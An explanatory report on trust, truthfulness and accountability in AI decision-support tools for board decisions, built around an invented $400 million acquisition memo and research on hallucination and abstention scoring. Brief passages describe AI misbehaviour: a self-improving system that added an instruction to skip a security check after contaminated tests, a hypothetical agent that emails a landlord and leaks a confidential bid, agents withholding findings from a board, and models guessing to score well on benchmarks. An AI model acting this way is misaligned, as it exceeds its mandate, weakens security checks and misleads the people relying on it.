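# Trust, truthfulness and accountability in AI tools for high-stakes corporate decisions

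## How companies use AI to prepare large decisions

A decision-support tool is an AI system that supplies facts, analysis, forecasts or recommendations for a decision that a person or board makes. Companies use these tools to prepare acquisitions, investments, closures, senior appointments and the papers directors read before a board meeting. Most current tools use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, connected to the company's documents. Older ones use statistical models that predict a number, such as next quarter's earnings, from past data.

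Automated decisions differ from decision support because they take effect without anyone approving them. The 2,000 chief executives surveyed for IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and they expect 48% by 2030. Typical examples are updating prices, allocating stock and rerouting shipments. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) makes the same distinction in legal terms, between decision-making authority and decision support.

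A board with forty minutes for an item and a single memo that ends in one recommendation may in effect approve the AI tool's choice rather than make its own. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* (2026), a note on English company law, advises treating AI output as one input among several.

A high-stakes decision is costly, hard to reverse and likely to be examined afterwards. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) similarly defines strategic decisions as those that commit significant resources, carry significant risk and affect long-term performance. Examples include entering a market and buying a company.

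Large corporate decisions are hard to reverse, rare, slow to show results and open to later scrutiny. These features matter more than size for how far anyone can rely on a tool. A retailer's pricing software may change thousands of prices a week. The retailer can see within a month whether margins rose, and can reverse a bad price the next morning. A company that buys a rival cannot easily undo the purchase. It may make one such purchase in ten years and wait several years for the result. It never learns what would have happened if it had not bought the rival. That leaves almost no track record for judging the tool on this kind of decision. If the purchase goes badly, shareholders, regulators or a court may go through the papers and ask what the directors knew and what they checked.

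### An invented acquisition

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A manufacturer is considering buying a rival for $400 million. The seller has opened a data room, an online collection of contracts, accounts and correspondence that bidders may inspect. The manufacturer's deal team uses a decision-support tool to write a memo for the board based on those documents.

The memo contains 120 checkable claims, such as the rival's revenue in a given year or the expiry date of a supply contract. Fifteen of them are material claims, meaning that the board would decide differently or pay a different price if one were false. The memo also forecasts a 70% chance that combining the two firms will save more than $30 million a year, and recommends that the manufacturer buy the rival.

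The board will vote on the purchase, so it is the decision owner, meaning the named person or body that takes the decision and must justify it. The software firm that supplies the tool is the vendor. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool.

Different parts of the memo need different kinds of scrutiny. A reader can look up the rival's revenue today but cannot check the savings until years after the purchase, and even then a single outcome will not show whether 70% was the right number. Whether to buy depends partly on what the manufacturer wants and can afford, which is not in the data room.

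### How the tool writes the memo, and where errors enter

The tool is built around a language model. The model's developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. It writes its answer a fragment at a time. The rival's contracts were not in its training text, so the tool also needs retrieval software, which cuts the data room's documents into passages, searches for those relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The first kind of error, the wrong source, can occur during this search. If the search returns a draft of last year's accounts instead of the signed version, the model may summarise the draft perfectly, but the memo will still contain a false claim, backed by a real document.

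A model can misread a passage even when it has found the right one. It may take thousands for millions, report a fifteen-month figure as annual revenue, or drop the exception at the end of a contract clause. It can also fabricate, or "hallucinate", by presenting an invented fact, figure, quotation or source as real. A language model generates likely text, so its memo can include a plausible figure for a factory's capacity even when the data room has none, and readers cannot tell from the style of the sentence that the figure is invented.

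In many tools, the language model does calculations by writing a formula or short program that ordinary software runs. This prevents most arithmetic errors but not errors in the formula itself. If the formula double-counts a $5 million saving from closing a warehouse, a true total of $27 million becomes $32 million, which puts the estimate above the $30 million threshold that determines the forecast.

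By late 2026, many of these tools work as agents. The model plans a series of steps, opens files, runs searches and calculations, and uses the results to choose the next step. Sometimes several agents divide the work. An agent can go through thousands of documents when a human team would read only a sample. But an early mistake carries into all the work that depends on it, and a busy deal team is unlikely to retrace the agent's steps.

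A memo can be correct in all 120 claims and still badly mislead the board by leaving something out, such as the fact that the rival's largest customer may cancel its contract if the company changes hands. Checking every claim against its source will not reveal the omission. The recommendation can also be wrong when the facts are correct and complete. The purchase might breach a limit in the manufacturer's loan agreements, or the tool might never have compared it with the cost of building a new factory. These are errors of judgement about the buyer's situation, which the seller's documents hardly mention.

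### What boards and executives do with these tools

The best-known case is Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). The agent is supplied by Board Intelligence, which sells software and advice to boards, and covers financial analysis, cybersecurity, sustainability and acquisitions. *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* (Quinn) reports that the agent has access to confidential papers and runs in a controlled environment with strict access controls.

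Nicola Putland, Lloyds' corporate governance director, told Retail Banker International that the bank was trialling AI tools to prepare better for discussions. Executives mainly use the agent before meetings. The supplier's chief executive makes the larger claim that the agent can reduce human bias in board decisions.

Some investment firms have gone somewhat further and added AI to the groups that make decisions. General Atlantic, an American growth investor, has added a non-voting AI called Ada to its five-person investment committee. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, Ada draws on the firm's deal records from the past 45 years and agrees with the team in 80–90% of cases. This doesn't show that Ada is right that often, because the team can be wrong. The Abu Dhabi companies IHC and MGX have AI observers on their boards. A few boards elsewhere have given an AI system a vote, which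 raises questions of company law.

Other boards want AI to raise objections more than to give answers. Birchall writes that a director at one company that makes frequent acquisitions asks the AI to argue against every deal. Bana and Julka describe an experiment in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein. The AI helped mainly by interrupting settled patterns of thinking and slowing the discussion down, and this benefit depended on executives being willing to question its output.

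Estimates of how common these practices are vary considerably with who runs the survey. OnBoard (2026), a vendor of board software, surveyed 531 governance professionals and found that 92% of the directors among them had used AI for board work in the previous six months. The figure was 82% among 104 directors of US public companies in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, a survey run jointly with the research institute of Diligent, another board-software vendor.

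For *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, the business school researchers Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) ran a survey with the board-software firm Orgbrain. About 73% of respondents had at least experimented with AI in board work, but only 19% used it often. The researchers note that respondents selected themselves and that the figures are an upper bound for Norwegian boards.

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed company secretaries, in-house lawyers and similar staff who run board meetings at 92 public companies. The accounting and consulting firm conducted the survey with the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association. Of those surveyed, 71% did not know whether directors had used AI for meeting-related work, and 47% said their company did not expressly support such use. These answers do not contradict the vendors' figures, because directors can use a private ChatGPT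 account without telling anyone. In the Norwegian survey, 82% of those who named their tools used consumer or public ones.

The reported figures also vary with small changes in wording. Board Intelligence, the supplier of the Lloyds agent, surveyed 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in 2026. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, written for the company by Pantelides (2026), reported that 84% of boards had discussed which decisions should remain human-led. Birchall cites a Board Intelligence figure of 49% for boards "actively reviewing" the question. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reported that 98% had discussed involving AI in board decisions, but the company's own announcement gives that figure only for discussion of quantum computing.

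The surveys agree more closely on how directors use the tools, which is mostly for preparation. Summarising board papers was the most common task in the OnBoard survey, reported by 54% of the directors who use AI. Lang and colleagues found that 40% used it to read and summarise papers in advance, compared with 20% for risk assessment and 19% for scenario planning. Summarising carries a risk, because a director who relies on the summary may never open the original. If the summary drops a caveat, that is an omission of the kind described above.

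Capgemini Research Institute, part of a consultancy that sells AI services, surveyed 500 executives in August and September 2025 and found that 17% used AI actively in strategic decisions and another 42% used it selectively. Use has probably grown since then. When AI contradicts their judgement, 1% said they follow it, 16% override it, 39% go through the reasoning with the tool, 27% take the matter to their team, and 17% have the tool run the analysis again or produce a new recommendation. By spring 2026, 64% of chief executives surveyed by IBM Institute for Business Value, part of a company that sells AI systems, said they were comfortable basing major strategic decisions on AI-generated input. Both surveys rely on executives' own accounts, and neither tracked the outcomes of decisions.

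Companies seem to use AI most heavily in acquisitions, though estimates vary by a factor of two. The consultancy Bain (2026) found that 45% of more than 300 executives in the field used AI tools, while Deloitte (2026) put the share of organisations using generative AI in mergers and acquisitions at 90%. Both firms sell advice on deals. Half of 1,000 dealmakers regularly used AI in due diligence, the buyer's investigation of a target, according to Datasite's *Most Dealmakers Say Human-Only Decision-Making Is No Longer Defensible in Complex Deals* (2026). Datasite sells data rooms and AI tools for deals, and it commissioned the survey from a research arm of the Financial Times Group. In the same survey, 45% said that the decision to sign should always remain human.

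Bain also describes work similar to the invented manufacturer's. A media company used AI to estimate a target's cost base from public sources such as LinkedIn profiles, and adjusted its valuation to reflect the savings it then expected. After the purchase, the forecast was "within 90% of actuals", which presumably means it was off by at most 10%. In another merger, two commodity buyers used an AI model to produce a joint purchasing plan in about two months instead of more than twelve, and they anticipate savings of $100 million. An adviser selected these successes, and the $100 million is still a forecast. The examples show that the task is feasible, but not how often such estimates fail.

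Companies have adopted AI faster than they have set up ways to check its output. In Deloitte's survey of governance staff, only 8% of public companies expect human review, source validation or accuracy checks when directors use AI for board work. Capgemini Research Institute found that 25% of organisations had systems to validate, explain and review AI-informed output, while 51% of executives said such systems would help them.

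A board that intends to rest a $400 million purchase on a memo like the manufacturer's needs three things:

- **Trustworthiness:** the tool and its supplier must deserve reliance for the stated task, and there must be evidence that they do.
- **Truthfulness:** what the tool states must be true, and it must not mislead by what it leaves out.
- **Accountability:** a named decision owner must have to explain and justify the decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

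## Specifying what the tool must be trusted to do

Before the manufacturer's board relies on the acquisition memo, someone at the company has to write down which tasks the tool must perform, how well, and what evidence would show that it can. The deal team can't infer these requirements from directors saying that they trust a tool, since they may mean only that it has served them well so far or that they have stopped checking its output. Research on trust, much of it older than today's language models, helps the company decide what to include.

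### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. This attitude influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. A director with 300 pages to read by morning may rely on an AI summary while trusting it very little.

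People can rely on automation too much or too little, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In the acquisition, accepting an invented figure for a factory's capacity would be misuse, and ignoring a correct warning about the rival's largest customer because it came from software would be disuse.

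Whether a tool and its supplier are trustworthy does not depend on how confident users feel. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has criticised the common aim of building more trust. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) says that sensible people want to place both trust and mistrust where they are deserved. Trust is well placed in matters where the other party is reliable, competent and honest. O'Neill's talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives the example of savers who placed too much trust in the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The 64% of chief executives who told IBM's researchers that they were comfortable basing major decisions on AI input were reporting an attitude, which is good news only if their tools deserve that trust.

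In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) propose a test of whether users' trust in a tool has the right cause. A deal team might trust a tool because its screens look polished. Good design often accompanies a good model because a rich vendor can afford both, but the design does not make the answers right. The test is to measure users' trust, make the tool better or worse, and measure their trust again. If it does not change, they call it unwarranted, even if the tool happens to be good.

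### What the board would be trusting

Lee and See describe a definition from management research as the most widely accepted definition of trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Monitoring matters to a board because directors need to trust the tool only for work that nobody will check, such as an agent's search through thousands of documents for awkward clauses. They no longer need to trust it for a revenue figure once someone has checked that figure against the signed accounts.

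Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See match these with three features of automation: performance, purpose and process.

Ability means skill within a particular domain. Colleagues may trust a technical specialist to analyse data but not to make the first call to an important customer. A tool that extracts contract dates almost perfectly may be poor at estimating merger savings, so its record on dates is no reason to believe its savings figure. The matching feature of automation is performance, which means what the automation does and how reliably. For the memo, the manufacturer would ask how often the tool has reported revenues and expiry dates correctly when staff already knew the answers.

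Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because a person can be consistently selfish. Mayer and colleagues note that predictability is not enough either, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable but makes employees less willing to bring any. In automation, the corresponding feature is process, meaning how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. A tool could also be predictable in the wrong way, for example by always dropping unfavourable footnotes. The manufacturer can set principles for the memo and check that the tool follows them. The tool should prefer signed accounts to drafts, cite a page for each fact, and report when the data room does not contain an answer.

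Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive. Software has no motives, so Lee and See replace benevolence with purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended. For example, a vendor may have built its tool to help lawyers find clauses, while the deal team now uses it to forecast savings.

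These qualities can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a possible mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to the employee. The employee might hesitate to admit a mistake, because the mentor may use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. An accurate, carefully built tool raises a similar worry if its vendor also works for the seller.

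People also differ in how readily they trust, so two directors can read the same test results and come away with different levels of comfort. This is one reason to write the standard down. The standard should be set separately for each task, because a single verdict on the tool would hide differences in how well it handles each one. Jacovi and colleagues quote a researcher, Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents well and equally sure that it will crash on long ones.

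### Whether anyone can trust an AI at all

Some philosophers reject the idea of trusting a machine. They draw on *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his goodwill.

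Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to AI. A person who trusts someone to do something is confident that they will do it, believes them competent, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. These conditions can all hold for an AI system. But trust, in Ryan's view, also includes the possibility of betrayal and a belief that the trusted person acts out of goodwill, or out of a commitment that others can blame them for breaking. An AI system can neither care that somebody is counting on it nor bear moral responsibility. When it fails, its users can be disappointed but not betrayed, as with a broken lift. They can only predict how it will perform from how it has performed before, which Ryan calls reliance. Similarly, women whose sexist employer treats them well only for fear of legal sanctions can rely on him without trusting him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same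 conclusion about medicine.

Ryan was criticising the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had asked in 2019 that the technology itself be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations around it. Ryan's concern is partly that, in practice, talk of trustworthy AI can shift responsibility from the firms that build and use the technology to the technology itself, which cannot be held responsible.

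One reply is to direct the trust at those firms, so that the manufacturer relies on the tool and either trusts or distrusts the vendor. Ryan accepts this, and gives the example of eBay, whose users rely on the website and trust the company. Trust in groups and institutions is an established topic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though philosophers disagree about whether trust in an organisation is anything more than trust in its members.

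Jacovi and colleagues reply differently, by taking goodwill out of the definition. They hold that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep a contract, meaning a description of the behaviour people expect, which need not be a legal agreement. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong. They prefer the word "trust" to "reliance" because people attribute intentions to AI, though the researchers agree that it has none. In their account, the system's capabilities reflect the developer's intentions.

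Ryan would presumably call this reliance, but the disagreement seems to be largely about the word, since both sides agree that software has no motives of its own. Defining trustworthiness as deserving reliance for a stated task avoids most of his objection because it assumes nothing about motives. One weakness of the contract view, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, is that someone's belief that an AI will keep a contract may be unrelated to whether it can. A written contract therefore doesn't help the board without evidence that the tool can keep it.

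### Whose interests the tool serves

It makes sense to ask whether a vendor is benevolent, though it makes little sense to ask this about software. Few vendors would pass if goodwill motivated by profit did not count. Baier's remarks about shopkeepers are more realistic. Customers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They may also trust him to wish them no harm, at least while this does not reduce his profits. The manufacturer should therefore look for where its interests diverge from the vendor's profits.

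A vendor that earns a fee on each completed deal gains when its tool recommends buying. Even with a flat subscription, the vendor benefits from pleasing whoever renews it, and a deal team that has spent six months on a purchase may prefer an encouraging memo. If the team's bonuses depend on closing, the person who writes the tool's instructions may ask for the case in favour of the purchase and receive only that. The board can ask to see those instructions.

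A vendor also gains when buyers trust its product more than they should. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, observes that misplaced trust can be valuable to people in the business of duping others. Most vendors are not in that business, but their claims of accuracy or reduced bias are still weak evidence, so the manufacturer needs results from someone who does not profit from the sale.

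Ties to other parties are harder to see. Suppose the tool's vendor also runs the data room, and the seller pays for it. The vendor then has a customer on each side of a $400 million negotiation. The vendor may keep the two businesses separate, but the manufacturer will not know unless it asks. An investor in the vendor might also own shares in the rival, or the bank advising on the purchase might earn a commission on the software. Such ties may be harmless, and disclosure lets the board judge whether they are.

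The deal team's questions to the tool can be as sensitive as the documents. Anyone who saw the team ask what savings would justify paying $430 million would learn that the manufacturer might go above $400 million. A vendor could store such questions, let its staff read them, or use them to train a model that competitors also use. Directors who paste board papers into personal AI accounts create the same exposure, and those accounts are not covered by any terms the company has negotiated.

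Mayer and colleagues suggest that evidence of integrity comes first, because third parties can supply it, while evidence of benevolence builds up through direct dealings. As a new customer, the manufacturer should therefore start by speaking to the vendor's other customers and asking the vendor for signed declarations about how it earns money from the deal, its ties to the seller and the advisers, and its use of data. If a declaration proves false, the manufacturer has someone to hold responsible, which meets part of Ryan's concern.

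### Why lists of principles cannot be tested as they stand

Companies often start from published principles instead of a particular task. The European expert group's guidelines list seven requirements, including technical robustness, transparency, fairness and accountability, and divide each into narrower factors. Jacovi and colleagues tried to match each factor with a standard kind of documentation and a method of analysis. They could name neither for "fallback plan and general safety", and only a kind of documentation for auditability. Researchers have probably filled some of these gaps since 2020.

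A more basic problem, which new methods will not solve, is that a single principle such as fairness can imply conflicting tests. Suppose that a company uses a tool to shortlist candidates for a senior post. Of 100 candidates under fifty, 40 meet the criteria, and of 100 candidates over fifty, 20 do. A tool that judges everyone correctly passes a test of equal error rates, but it shortlists 40% of the younger group and 20% of the older, so it fails a test of equal selection rates. To shortlist 30% of each group, it would have to reject at least ten qualified younger candidates and accept at least ten unqualified older ones. As Jacovi and colleagues point out, each formal measure captures a different aspect of fairness and no solution satisfies them all. The company therefore has to choose which measure the tool must meet, because a policy that only requires it to be "fair" does not specify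 one.

A requirement of "99% accuracy" would still allow about one false claim in a memo containing 120 claims, and that claim could be one of the 15 material ones. The requirement also doesn't specify whether an omission counts as an error.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. In a software purchase, the vendor may have that power if its sales documents supply both the definition and the proof that the product meets it. The deployer can avoid this by writing its own requirement before it sees a demonstration.

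### The form of a usable requirement

*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the idea of a contract into a procedure. Someone writes down what they want to trust the model to do, collects evidence of how it behaves, and estimates how likely it is to succeed. They then weigh that estimate against the consequences of failure and decide how closely people should be involved. The paper argues that this requires only observing the model's behaviour from outside, not understanding its inner workings. Jacovi and colleagues give reasoning a larger role, since a doctor seems more trustworthy when citing respectable studies, even to a patient who cannot follow them. Page references can make a memo seem more trustworthy in a similar way, and a reader can also look them up.

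A usable requirement has six parts: the task, the conditions, the tolerated error, the evidence, an expiry date, and what happens on failure.

The conditions are needed because a test result applies only to work that resembles the test. They should also limit what the tool may do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. The babysitter means well but has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him. Most people understand such limits without being told, but an AI agent may not. If the deal team asks it to find a missing lease, it might email the seller's landlord and reveal a confidential bid.

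The expiry date is needed because the tool will change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, survey systems that alter their own instructions, memories and tools, and warn that such changes can invalidate earlier checks. In one experiment they describe, contaminated test tasks led a system to add an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. Few corporate tools rewrite themselves this thoroughly, but an agent that stores notes between tasks can behave differently from one month to the next without a new version number.

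For the factual part of the acquisition memo, the requirement might read as follows.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Report facts about the rival from the data room, with a document and page for each. List every contract that the other party may end if the rival changes hands. |
| Conditions | Use signed documents where they exist, and mark drafts as drafts. Read files only, and contact nobody. The vendor may not keep the deal team's questions or train models on them. |
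| Tolerated error | No false claim among the 15 material ones, and at most two among the other 105. No missed change-of-ownership clause in a contract worth over $10 million a year. |
| Evidence | A test on the manufacturer's own contracts and accounts, run by staff outside the deal team. A check of all 15 material claims in the finished memo. The vendor's signed declarations. |
| Expiry date | The day of the board's vote or 90 days after the test, whichever comes first. At once if the model, search software, instructions or stored notes change. |
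| On failure | After one false material claim, the deal team withdraws the memo, tells the chair and checks all 120 claims before any vote. If the vendor has hidden a tie or misused data, the company secretary suspends the tool. |

The company has to defend the limits on error it chooses and define what counts as a false claim. No test beforehand could show that the tool will make zero errors on material claims, so people have to check all 15. For most of the other 105 claims, the board would be relying on the test results. It would also be relying on them for missed clauses, because a reader who checks only what the memo contains will never find a contract that the tool overlooked.

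The forecast needs a separate requirement because nobody can check the 70% before the vote. The manufacturer can require the tool to list each saving once, with the assumption behind it and the name of a manager who considers it achievable. That would make it much easier to notice if the tool had double-counted the $5 million from closing a warehouse.

The recommendation is even harder to specify because it depends on the buyer's circumstances. The company could require the tool to compare the purchase with building a new factory and to list the limits in the company's loan agreements. It could also have the deal team write the recommendation instead.

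## Specifying what counts as a truthful output

The manufacturer requires that none of the 15 material claims be false, but it has not yet defined a false claim. Suppose the memo gives the rival's revenue as $210 million, matching the signed accounts. The tool copied the figure correctly, but the figure is wrong because the seller booked $12 million of the following year's sales early. To decide whether this counts as an error, the manufacturer has to separate several properties that people often lump together as accuracy.

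### Truth, honesty, fidelity, calibration and completeness

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. An honest system can therefore be wrong. Suppose the tool's training text included an old press article that put the rival's headcount at 1,200, and the tool repeats that number although the payroll file lists 900. The claim is false, but the tool is honest because it stated what its internal information supports.

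Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard, mainly because outsiders can check it. They can compare a statement with the facts without settling what it means for software to believe something. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for a convenient falsehood, the system may also come to believe the falsehood, and could then repeat it without breaking an honesty rule. Evans and colleagues also describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that others at the company know to be untrue, so that the company has lied even though the spokesperson has not. A group of AI agents could mislead a board in the same way if one agent finds a legal dispute in the data room and the agent that writes the memo never receives that finding. The tool's own account of its reasoning does not settle whether it was honest, because the account may be a rationalisation.

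Fidelity means that a claim matches the source it cites. The $210 million figure matches its source but is false. The tool can also make a true claim that its source doesn't support. For example, it might find no lease for the rival's warehouse, write that the lease runs until 2031, cite an unrelated page, and happen to be right. The board should not accept that claim either, because the same process is likely to produce a wrong date next time.

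Some research on fabrication considers only whether a model's output is faithful to its source documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one influential mathematical theory defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A vendor that promises "no hallucinations" may mean only that its tool's statements all appear in the source documents, so the buyer should ask what the promise covers.

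A tool is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks 20 claims in a memo as 80% certain and 16 are true, it is well calibrated, even though four claims are false. If all 20 are true, the claims are truthful but the tool is underconfident.

A complete memo contains everything that would change the decision or the price. A memo that leaves out the largest customer's right to cancel is incomplete, even if it passes every other test. A complete memo can still be partly false, for example if it lists every important contract but misstates the notice period in one of them.

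Evans and colleagues leave completeness out of their main standard. They distinguish narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which also requires being informative, being well calibrated and not misleading people with true statements. They build on the narrow version because they think the broad one is too vague for developers to follow or for outsiders to judge. The narrow version allows a system to stay silent almost always, which may suit a general chatbot but does not suit a board about to spend $400 million.

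The manufacturer can define completeness more precisely than a regulator could, because it knows what decision the memo is for. It has already required a list of every contract that the other party may end if the rival changes hands. For omissions that nobody anticipated, Evans and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change the reader's mind. A tool that left out something it found must then reveal it, decline to answer, or state a plain falsehood that somebody can catch. This does not help if the tool never found the missing document.

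### Who decides what is true

Any standard of truth needs a judge, and the judge will sometimes be wrong. Evans and colleagues therefore focus on preventing "negligent falsehoods", statements that were unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system of the day could have recognised this. The inflated revenue figure is false but probably not negligent, because the tool had only the signed accounts to rely on. Quoting a draft when the signed version sat in the same folder would be negligent. The distinction matters when the manufacturer complains to the vendor, but the board overpays either way, so the company should count every falsehood and record separately which ones the tool could have avoided.

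Evans and colleagues warn that the body they propose to rule on AI statements could become something like Orwell's Ministry of Truth. Political interests might capture it. Its early mistakes might become precedent, especially if later AI judges learn from earlier rulings.

They reply that the standard should target only egregious falsehoods, and that the judges should treat many rulings as provisional and often publish their reasons. An AI system should be allowed to express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They concede that caveats might become so common that readers ignore them, as customers ignore terms of service, and that a caveat may not protect some people from skilled deception.

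A company faces a smaller version of the same problem. A chief executive who wants the deal could have staff strike out a pessimistic estimate as "unsupported". A growth rate accepted in one memo can be repeated as established fact in the next five. Someone outside the deal team should therefore judge the claims, such as an in-house lawyer for contracts and the financial controller for accounts. On contested matters, such as whether demand for the rival's main product will last, the memo should report who disagrees and why, and nobody should mark either view as false.

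For the rest, the manufacturer can treat a claim as false if it differs, by more than normal rounding, from the best evidence the checker can obtain before the vote. Under this working definition, the $210 million figure is false if an accountant discovers the early bookings in time. No definition can keep the error out of the memo if nobody discovers them.

### Why language models fabricate

In November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for. The three answers, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", were all wrong. None of the systems replied that it did not know.

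*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such answers to how developers train and grade models. A revised version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would learn things that follow patterns, such as spelling, better than arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday does not appear in the training text, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

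Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, producing valid statements and telling valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on the first is at least about twice its error rate on the second. In a simplified setting, it follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because those appear many times. The capacity of a private company's factory probably appears rarely, as many birthdays do, so a model is more likely to get it wrong.

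These results do not make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never fabricate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

Later training should teach models to do the same, and it does reduce fabrication. But developers choose among models by their test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

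Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. On a set of difficult factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

Retrieval helps because the model can read the contract instead of guessing what it contains. But when the search finds nothing, a model that learned to guess on tests still tends to guess. Other errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A later reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered one.

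The account of the first stage is based on a proof, and later experiments largely support it. The account of grading is plausible but less well tested. The researchers show that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but have not shown that models would fabricate less if the leading benchmarks changed their rules.

### Scoring answers against "I don't know"

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If the tool should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, the expected score from answering is

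p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 points, and at 0.9 it is 9 points. The table compares ordinary scoring with the 9-point penalty.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
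| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Abstains | 0.00 | 0.00 |

General benchmarks have to set t somewhat arbitrarily because the harm from an error depends on the use, but a company can estimate that harm for its own use. Suppose that when the tool abstains, an analyst spends $200 worth of time finding the answer, and that a false minor claim costs an average of $2,000 to correct later. Answering is cheaper on average when the chance of error is below 200/2,000, or 10%, so the tool should answer when it is more than 90% likely to be right. For a material claim that could shift the price by $2 million, the same calculation gives a threshold of 99.99%. Nobody could show that a tool's confidence is accurate to that degree, which is another reason for people to check all 15 material claims.

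A threshold of 90% is also too low for the other 105 claims. If the tool were exactly 90% sure of each, the memo would contain about ten false claims, but the manufacturer tolerates only two. For the memo to stay within that limit on average, about 98% of the claims must be true. A threshold of 98% corresponds to a penalty of 49 points.

The rule works only if the tool can estimate its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains models on a rescaled version of the rule and states that this version provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model estimates its probability of success accurately.

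### What the models of 2026 have changed

Newer models fabricate less than older ones, and some adjust their answers to a stated penalty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-5 fabricates significantly less, especially when it reasons before answering, but still does so sometimes. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule written into each question. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than always answering "I don't know". The questions were deliberately obscure, and a tool given the relevant contract should do much better. Vendors have also released stronger models since.

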